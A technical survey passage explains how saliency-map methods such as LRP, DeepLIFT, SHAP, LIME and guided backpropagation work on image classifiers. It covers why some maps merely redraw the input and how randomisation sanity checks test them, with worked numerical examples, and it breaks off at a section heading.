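Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of each layer, working backward to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount each unit receives its relevance. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

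Under the basic rule, each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received on the forward pass. If unit i contributes z_ij to the input of unit j, and z_j is the total input of unit j including its constant term (the bias), then

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

The two-pixel network starts with a relevance of 4. All of it goes to the first ReLU, because the second outputs zero. The first ReLU's input is a − b = 2, to which a contributes 3 and b contributes −1. So a gets 3/2 × 4 = 6 and b gets −1/2 × 4 = −2.

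These scores are the same as those from gradient times input, because each unit's activation appears in the numerator at one layer and the denominator at the next. The activations cancel, leaving only the weights along each path and the value of the pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues derived this in 2016 for networks with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirmed the match in an experiment. The equivalence does not extend to units such as sigmoids, for which Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps.

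The basic LRP rule therefore does not solve saturation in ReLU networks. In Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1, which is a bias term, and nothing to x, even though they credit LRP with avoiding flat regions.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when z_j is close to zero, because the ratio z_ij / z_j can then be enormous. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, at the cost of losing some relevance. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

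R_i = sum over j of (α × z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β × z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) × R_j, with α + β = 1.

Here z⁺ keeps only the positive contributions and z⁻ only the negative ones. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the rule that keeps only positive contributions. In the two-pixel network, pixel a then gets the full 4 and pixel b gets 0. The scores still add up to the logit, but the map no longer shows that b lowered it.

Montavon and colleagues derived similar rules using deep Taylor decomposition, which makes a separate linear approximation at each unit. They note that scoring pixels only positively means assuming that nothing in the image counts against the class. That assumption is often false. In a handwritten "1", for example, Bach and colleagues point out that a horizontal bar at the top would be evidence for a "7". Ancona and colleagues found that blanking out the pixels with negative scores in an image of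 a digit raised the output, so the network was using evidence against the class. Keeping only positive contributions also makes maps less sensitive to which class is being explained.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to deal with saturation in a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the input and a baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much every unit changes between the two. On the backward pass, it replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with a ratio:

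multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input.

This is the Rescale rule. In the saturation example, with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. Its multiplier is therefore −1 / −2 = 1/2, whereas its gradient is 0. The two minus signs in f cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x gives a score of 1. The rule also removes the jump in the score for ReLU(x − 10), since x = 10.1 gets a score of only 0.1.

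The 2016 version of the DeepLIFT paper describes a test on simulated DNA, where the patterns that matter are known in advance. A network was trained to detect whether two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, appear together in a sequence. In a sequence containing both, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA.

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness in most networks, although not in those that multiply the outputs of units together, as some recurrent networks do. It also lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks,

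ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)),

which have the same output for every input. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

The Rescale rule can also give no credit to an input that matters. For min(x1, x2), it gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately so that both inputs can get credit.

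### Methods that only query the network

Some methods need no gradients. They change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs, so they work on any model that someone can query, including one whose weights are secret.

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. The score of a pixel or patch is the output for the full image minus the output with that part covered. In the two-pixel network, setting a to zero lowers the logit from 4 to 0, and setting b to zero raises it from 4 to 6, so the scores are 4 and −2. The scores add up to 2, not to the logit of 4, because the effect of each pixel depends on the other.

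Each score is easy to interpret because it is a measured change in the model's output. But the map depends on patch size. Ancona and colleagues found that small patches gave scattered maps, while larger ones gave maps concentrated on the main subject. Covering every part of the image in turn is also slow, and one elaborate version of the method took hours for a single image.

Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. In the earlier network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), y is 1 at u = v = 1. Setting either input to zero leaves y at 1, so both inputs score 0, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0. No pair of scores can match the effects of all three removals, because u and v would each have to score 0 and together add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of every possible removal unless the network behaves linearly.

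LIME changes many parts of the input at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around it. For a photograph, LIME usually divides the image into patches of similar colour, creates many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits

output ≈ w_0 + w_1 × z_1 + ... + w_n × z_n,

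where z_i is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and copies closer to the original count for more. The weights w_i are the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the procedure has several sources of uncertainty, one of which is that a new random sample can change the scores. Nor do the scores have to satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues add that nothing guarantees the sampled copies will leave a saturated region.

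SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the output among the parts of the input using Shapley values from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the change in output when that part is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. In the two-pixel network with a baseline of zero, adding a first raises the logit by 6, and adding b then lowers it by 2. If b comes first, it changes nothing, and a then adds 4. The averages are 5 for a and −1 for b, which add up to the total change of 4. In the redundant example, u and v get 1/2 each.

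Lundberg and Lee showed that only one method in a broad class, the one based on Shapley values, has a certain set of desirable properties. Integrated Gradients also has good theoretical support and can give different scores, so their result doesn't settle which method to use. For min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is "somewhat subjective".

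Computing exact Shapley values for images takes too much computation. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and trying one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Software therefore samples some combinations and usually groups pixels into patches. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that make the result equal the Shapley values if it includes every combination. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT over many baselines, but it needs access to the network's weights.

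All these methods must replace the missing parts with something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common choices for SHAP: filling in values from a reference regardless of what is visible, or values that are likely given the visible parts. The two are equivalent only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. The first choice is easier, but it creates images unlike those in the training data.

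Recent query-only methods search for the regions that best support an answer. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most, which takes about 2,000 runs of the model to rank 64 regions. The paper's own method, TRACE, looks directly for a small set of regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues applied it to wrong answers from models that answer questions about pictures, and intervening on the selected regions corrected 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for another. This is stronger evidence than a plausible map because it shows that the regions affected the answer, though it does not show that TRACE found everything the model used.

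### Where the methods coincide

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give the same scores in a linear model when the baseline is zero. All but occlusion also agree in any ReLU network without biases. Scaling the input of such a network up from zero scales every unit's input by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays the same.

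This agreement can fail when the network has biases. Basic LRP still matches gradient times input in a ReLU network, as long as its denominators include the biases, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can differ from both, as they did in the saturation example. Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT usually remained close to each other, so DeepLIFT can stand in for Integrated Gradients with less computation in networks that don't multiply units together.

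Agreement is poor across a wider range of methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method builds in choices about what to compare the input with and how to divide up the difference, so a map means little unless its author reports those choices. The table lists some of them, with the computation typically needed to explain one class.

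| Method | Uses the true gradient? | Needs a baseline? | Level of detail | Needs the weights? | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No | Pixel | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | Pixel | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Zero, implicitly | Pixel | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, along a path | Yes | Pixel | Yes | Usually 20–300 forward and backward |
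| SmoothGrad | Yes, on noisy copies | No | Pixel | Yes | About 50 forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, to the last convolutional layer | No | Region | Yes | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Only in the Grad-CAM part | No | Pixel | Yes | 1 forward, 1 full and 1 partial backward |
| LRP | No, but the basic rule matches gradient times input in ReLU networks | No | Pixel | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
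| DeepLIFT | No, uses ratios of changes | Yes | Pixel | Yes | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | No | Yes, a replacement value | Pixel or region | No | 1 forward per part, plus 1 |
| LIME | No | Yes, a replacement value | Usually region | No | 1 forward per sampled copy |
| Kernel SHAP | No | Yes, one or many | Usually region | No | At least 1 forward per sampled combination |

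## Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A guided backpropagation map of a cat looks much like a line drawing of the cat, and it hardly changes when computed for a different class. To explain why, Nie and colleagues start with an untrained network, whose weights are random. They prove that guided backpropagation on this network returns approximately the input image for any class, so the cat in the map must come from the photograph.

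### Averaging the filters that responded

The network in the proof has an input layer, a convolutional layer with N filters followed by ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Each filter w_i is applied to every small patch y_j of the image. The logit for class k is

S_k = sum over i and j of V_ijk × ReLU(w_i · y_j),

where V_ijk is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. Nie and colleagues draw every filter value and every V_ijk independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

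On the backward pass, each patch of the map receives a weighted sum of the filters. For guided backpropagation, the sum is

sum over i of ReLU(V_ijk) × 1(w_i · y_j > 0) × w_i.

The forward mask keeps the filters that responded to the patch, and the backward mask keeps those with a positive weight to class k. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that pass both masks, each multiplied by its weight V_ijk. If there are many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of its terms. The filters and the outgoing weights are independent, so that average equals the average of ReLU(V_ijk) multiplied by the average of the filters that responded. The average of ReLU(V_ijk) is the same positive number for every class, so the result doesn't depend on the class.

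The other average gives back the patch. Think of the patch and the filters as arrows. A filter responds if it points to the same side as the patch. Among the filters that respond, the sideways parts are as often positive as negative, so they cancel. The parts along the patch are all positive, so they add up. Counting the filters that did not respond as zeros, the average is

(c / √(2π)) × y_j / ‖y_j‖,

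which is the patch itself, rescaled. Neighbouring patches overlap, but they agree about the pixels they share, so adding them up gives approximately the whole image. The copy isn't perfect. The formula divides each patch by its length ‖y_j‖, so faint patches come out stronger in the map than they were in the photograph.

A toy version with a two-pixel patch shows why both masks are needed. It has two copies of each of the filters (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), one with an outgoing weight of +1 and the other with −1. If the patch is (1, 0), only (1, 2) and (1, −2) respond.

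- Guided backpropagation keeps the +1 copies of those two filters, which add up to (2, 0), twice the patch.
- The plain gradient also subtracts the −1 copies, which leaves (0, 0).
- DeconvNet keeps the +1 copies of all four filters, whether they responded or not, and these also add up to (0, 0).

Guided backpropagation would still give (2, 0) for a class with all the outgoing weights reversed. In a real random network, the cancellation is never exact. Nie and colleagues prove that the plain gradient and DeconvNet give approximately Gaussian noise.

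The toy network has too few filters to work for every patch. It would turn (1, 1) into (0, 4), for example, because four directions don't cover the space evenly enough.

### Small filters and max-pooling

The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues derive an upper bound of roughly p/ε² filters for an error below ε, where p is the number of values in a patch. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image covers 27 values, so a few thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, the patch is effectively the whole image. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 15 million hidden units for the same error.

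Experiments support this. Nie and colleagues built a random convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3 and gave it a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels to make the computation feasible and kept adding hidden units. Even with 70,000, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than the convolutional network with 64 filters.

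DeconvNet lacks the forward mask, but max-pooling can have a similar effect. A unit that did not respond to its patch outputs zero, so it is rarely the maximum in its pooling window, and only the maximum receives the backward signal. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, DeconvNet produced a picture of the cat instead of noise. The match with the forward mask is imperfect, because a unit that responded can have a neighbour with a larger output, and a window in which no unit responded still passes the signal to one of them. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet maps.

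Depth makes little difference. In a deep random network, the signal reaching the first convolutional layer still behaves approximately like a set of random weights with mean zero, so the averaging argument applies there too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

### What changes in a trained network

Trained filters cover only some directions in the space of possible image patches. Many in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and mostly disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues call the regions of patch space that no filter responds to "dead zones". Later convolutional layers remove more patches, and the map shows what is left. Nie and colleagues describe this as partial image recovery.

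Their explanation of why the trained map ignores the class is weaker than their proof for random networks. They compared two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the incoming weights had nearly the same distribution. From this they infer that the guided map is about the same for every unit in that layer, so every class gets a positive combination of nearly identical maps. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and still connect to different features, so the evidence for trained networks is mainly experimental.

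In one of these, the researchers took 10,000 ImageNet images, picked two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the plain gradient, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. This is good evidence that the guided map barely depends on the class. The plain gradient's larger distance is only weak evidence that it is informative, since two maps of pure noise are also far apart, and the distance was large even in the random network.

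They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a great deal, but the guided map stayed almost the same, so a reader could not have told from it that the classification had changed.

In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part through the convolutional layers, the guided map showed less and less of the background. Extending the trained part past the start of the last convolutional block changed little, and using trained weights in the fully connected layers, which turn VGG-16's features into class scores, made almost no difference. In the reverse experiment, they randomised one layer and kept the others trained. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, while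 randomising a layer in the last convolutional block left it clean and free of background.

Nie and colleagues compared guided maps with the output of a very simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its left. The results looked alike at first glance, but the guided maps left out some background that the edge detector kept. ResNet-50, a network with skip connections that carry signals past some of its layers, gave similar guided maps with an added grid-like texture.

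Mahendran and Vedaldi had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier from a different experiment. They ran a photograph through the classifier AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were active and which positions max-pooling selected. Keeping these records fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all units. For deep layers, the resulting pictures barely differed. They compared the records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which preserves the positions of edges even when the strength of every frequency is scrambled. However, their plain gradient pictures changed almost as little with the starting unit as those from the other methods, which contradicts Nie and colleagues.

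### Multiplying non-negative matrices

The averaging argument covers guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a different reason why many other modified backward passes ignore the class. Their explanation applies to rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

Under this rule, a unit's relevance is shared out among the units below it in fractions z⁺_ij / z⁺_j. These fractions form a matrix with no negative entries. Sending relevance from the output to the pixels means multiplying it by one such matrix per layer:

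map = M1 × M2 × ... × Mn × R,

where M1 belongs to the layer nearest the pixels and R is the relevance at the top.

Each column of M1 is the map that one unit in the layer above would produce. Each column of the product M1 × M2 mixes the columns of M1 with no negative weights, so it lies between them. Multiplying by M3 mixes the columns again, and the cone they span narrows with every layer. In the limit, the cone shrinks to a single direction and the product has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of one column c. The map is then a multiple of c, whatever R is.

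Three small matrices are enough to see the effect:

M1 = [0.8, 0.4; 0.2, 0.6]

M2 = [0.5, 0.3; 0.5, 0.7]

M3 = [0.9, 0.4; 0.1, 0.6]

Semicolons separate the rows. The products are

M1 × M2 = [0.60, 0.52; 0.40, 0.48]

M1 × M2 × M3 = [0.592, 0.552; 0.408, 0.448].

The cosine similarity between the two columns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rises from 0.74 for M1 alone to 0.99 and then 0.997. As a result, even moving all the relevance from one top unit to the other barely changes the map. If the total relevance is 10, the two pixels get 5.92 and 4.08 when it all starts at the first top unit, and 5.52 and 4.48 when it all starts at the second.

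Negative entries prevent this. If the top right entry of each matrix becomes negative, the full product is [0.128, −0.392; 0.396, 0.056], and its columns are almost at right angles. Starting at the first top unit gives pixel values of 1.28 and 3.96, and starting at the second gives −3.92 and 0.56, so a different pixel stands out in each case.

The column c still depends on the photograph and on the early layers, which is why the maps look sensible. The later layers can only rescale it. Subtracting the map for one class from the map for another would not help, because the difference is another multiple of c. A real network has a finite number of layers, so its columns never become exactly parallel, and the theorem does not cover some cases, such as matrices whose columns tend to zero or to right angles with each other. But the columns can become nearly parallel quickly. Two multiplications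 were almost enough in the example above, and VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights.

Sixt and colleagues checked the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. They explained a random logit instead of the correct one, randomised the parameters of later layers, and compared the maps. They also sent two different random signals backward from the same layer and measured the cosine similarity between them as they moved toward the input. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT gave maps that depended on the later layers. Guided backpropagation also failed, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it because its backward mask depends on the signal, so its backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices.

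DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight converts one into the other. The two can then partly cancel, as in the matrices with negative entries above. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, positive and negative relevance each formed a separate chain, and DeepLIFT's maps converged like those of the other methods.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, measured the problem. They made maps with a trained VGG-16 for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring class of each image in a standard collection, and computed the correlation between the two maps. They also tried a pointing game on images that contain several kinds of object. A map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object it is supposed to explain. In a restricted version, they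 made one map per image, for the top class, and used it for every object.

| Method | Correlation, highest and lowest class | Pointing game | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |

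For the first three methods, a map made for the right object located it barely better than a map made for something else. RectGrad's result matters because Kim and colleagues had expected its threshold to fix the fault that Nie and colleagues found in guided backpropagation. When Khakzar and colleagues changed RectGrad to also let large negative signals pass, the correlation fell to 0.72. They add that in many images, even the plain gradient's maps look much the same for different classes.

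### Whether the maps still show what the network uses

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps resemble the input. They argue, however, that the maps show the input information the network uses to reach its decision and were never scores of importance.

Zheng and colleagues' theory covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP. All three remove terms from the backward signal in a way that makes it more similar to the network's activations, and Zheng and colleagues call any such rule a negative filtering rule. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and many filters, every negative filtering rule returns approximately the input, as measured by the cosine similarity between the map and the input. The proof holds for any weight distribution that favours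 no direction, not only a Gaussian one.

A second theorem, about depth, assumes that the weight vectors of different units are at right angles and equally long, which is nearly true of random weights in high dimensions. Then a backward signal that matches a layer's activations gives a map closer to the input than a random signal would, so alignment in the upper layers improves alignment in the lower ones. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the true gradient's rule in VGG-16 with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top, alignment rose steadily. It was higher with random weights than with trained ones, whose directions are less evenly spread.

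They also tested their theory against its rivals:

- Weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction but aren't Gaussian, aligned about as well as Gaussian weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did clearly worse. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues without contradicting it, because their theorem makes no prediction for other distributions.
- Setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero removed much of the map's content, while randomising them did not. Zheng and colleagues count this against the rank-one explanation. But matrices that are mostly zeros can easily have columns that are zero or at right angles, and the rank-one theorem excludes those cases.
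- Starting the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a high layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% that were above zero, gave nearly the same map.

The last test was aimed at an argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), where Binder, Weber and colleagues defend guided backpropagation and LRP on other grounds. They argue that strongly active features in the early layers tend to remain influential even after the layers above are randomised, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also found that covering the regions ranked highest by guided backpropagation lowered the network's confidence more than covering those ranked highest by the plain gradient. The small-activation test casts doubt on their explanation of why the maps stay similar, but it doesn't affect the covering result.

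Some evidence supports the claim that the maps show information the network uses. In the partly trained networks, the guided map lost what the convolutional layers had filtered out. When Zheng and colleagues replaced random weights with trained ones, leaves and branches disappeared from the map of a bird, while the bird's outline stayed. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs, many of them from categories that the network had not been trained on. With AlexNet, the cut-outs from guided maps overlapped with the true objects by 55.6% on average, against 46.3% for a blob that was the same for every photograph. The plain gradient did slightly better, at 57.1%.

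However, getting through the convolutional layers is not the same as affecting the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to address this by feeding guided maps back into a network, a ResNet18 with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as if they were photographs. For some images, the map alone produced nearly the same evidence for the class as the original photograph, and the network's answers to those images were more often correct. For others, the evidence changed drastically. This is an interesting way to separate easy images from hard ones, but the result would also be expected if the map were only a good drawing of the object, since a network may well recognise a horse from a drawing. Zheng and colleagues don't report a comparison with maps from an ordinary edge detector, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

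They ran the same test on networks with backdoors, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. The guided maps highlighted the triggers, but the map alone was enough to reproduce the network's response for only two of the four kinds of backdoor. The maps contained the right information because the trigger did determine the answer in these networks. But a map that redraws the image will include a visible trigger whether or not the network responds to it.

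Zheng and colleagues also use maps from successive layers to diagnose errors. The network had classified a photograph of a magnifying glass as a tub. A drain in the photograph became more prominent in the maps from layer to layer, and they concluded that it had caused the error. They may be right, but the maps can't confirm it, because the backward mask has removed the signals that would distinguish evidence for "tub" from evidence against it. An easy way to check would be to cover the drain and see whether the classification changes.

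Their account rebuts the claim that the maps have nothing to do with the network, which was always too strong for trained networks, but not the more specific claim that the maps fail to explain why the network chose one class over another. This also makes sense of Binder and colleagues' result. In a photograph with one main object, most of what survives the filtering belongs to that object, and covering it will usually lower the predicted class's score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided map shows both animals, so it doesn't isolate what counted towards "cat".

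## Testing saliency maps by randomising the network or its labels

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data. If a saliency map stays the same after random numbers replace those weights, the map can't be explaining anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests need no theory of how a method works, so they apply to any saliency method, not only the modified backward passes that Nie and colleagues analysed.

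For a linear classifier w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, the input gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights always changes the map. An edge detector, by contrast, doesn't use the network, so no change to the network would affect its output.

### The two tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network and compared its maps before and after. In one version, they randomised one layer at a time from the top down until no trained weights remained. In the other, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

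In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and the retrained network's explanations looked the same as before, those explanations could never have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

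The network-randomisation test used the classifier Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs, randomising it in 17 steps. It also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on two collections of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). The label test used only these smaller networks.

They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with the signed scores and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they also measured visual similarity with SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares small patches of the two maps, and HOG, which compares the directions of their edges. All four measures were close to zero when they compared a real map with random noise.

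Taking the absolute values of the scores can greatly change the rank correlation. If four pixels score 1, −2, 3 and −4 before randomisation and −1, −2, 3 and 4 afterwards, the rank correlation is −0.2 for the signed scores but 1 for their absolute values.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, on every network and dataset. For example, the guided maps from a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network.

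The evidence is a little less clear-cut than these verdicts suggest. Nie and colleagues saw the guided backpropagation map blur when they randomised VGG-16's first layer. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM would also have failed by that measure.

For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomised. SSIM, HOG and the absolute rank correlation also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed that the network's evidence for and against the class had changed completely.

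The outline remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients, and the structure of the image still dominated the result. The effect is strongest for MNIST, where the background pixels are zero and so always score zero.

The label test gave similar results. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed a lot, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed this time, but they still had positive scores across most of the digit, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were random. The same was true of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

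### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector and found that they looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. When they erased everything except the edges from a photograph, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps still looked much like those of the original. An object's edges often coincide with what a person expects the network to use, so anyone who reads the maps as an explanation risks confirmation bias.

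The plain input gradient can show edges in an image without any training, even in a network with one random filter. For example, suppose a row of pixels has values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the filter computes twice each pixel minus the pixel to its right. The network passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. Every ReLU is active except the one at the jump from 1 to 5, where the filter gives 2 − 5 = −3. Away from the ends of the row, the input gradient is 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1. It differs from 1 only at the two pixels beside the jump, although the filter was not designed to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed more generally that, for a 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that this pattern changes at edges.

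### Whether the choice of task decides the verdict

A map might also stay the same because it is correct for both networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random convolutional network both respond to the digit, and the correct map for each highlights it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in this situation are not evidence for or against the saliency method. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single centred object.

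They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the image. For one task, they erased the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the erasure. Its guided maps for intact digits clearly differed from those of a random network. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, both with 99% accuracy, and the guided maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.

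Yona and Greenfeld also paired ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, so that only one of the two determined the label. After training, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon. In a random network, and in one that had not been trained on the pairs, both methods highlighted both pictures. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

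Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, which they judged by eye, refute the claim that guided maps are always independent of training. But the result is consistent with the theory of image recovery, because the convolutional layers can learn to filter out an object that never affects the label. A network that has to recognise both espressos and baboons would need to keep both. The experiments don't test whether the guided map of such a network could separate the evidence for the two classes. Khakzar and colleagues found nearly identical guided maps for different classes, which suggests that it could not.

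### How much randomisation leaves in place

Binder and colleagues object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. It ranks guided backpropagation below the plain gradient, but their occlusion test ranked it above. They attribute the disagreement partly to how the first test randomises the network.

If only the top layers are random, the layers below still respond to the same features. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Areas such as grass and the surface of a lake were irrelevant in the LRP maps both before and after randomisation, because the trained layers hardly responded to them and so no faithful method could have made them important.

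Large inputs to a unit also tend to contribute more than small ones, even when the weights are random. Suppose a unit with random weights has equal numbers of large and small inputs, and the large ones are five times as large. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the large inputs make a positive contribution, the small ones match or exceed it only about 6% of the time.

Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of the classifier ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map also barely changed, because most of the relevance had bypassed the random layer through the skip connection. A faithful map should stay similar when the output has hardly changed.

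These arguments weaken any conclusion drawn from a partly randomised network. For example, *FedXCrop* (2026) tests a crop disease detector with 40 images and concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. After the classifier and the last block of features were randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.32 or less as randomisation extended to earlier layers. The 0.81 may reflect the layers that were still trained rather than a fault in SmoothGrad. The arguments do much less to defend guided backpropagation in the bone X-ray example, where no trained layer was left.

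The second problem is that noise scores well. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C),

where C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero as well. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The plain gradient of a deep ReLU network statistically resembles noise, so its low similarity after randomisation could come from the noise as well as from the change in weights. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only for a yes-or-no answer.

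### Signs, multipliers and text

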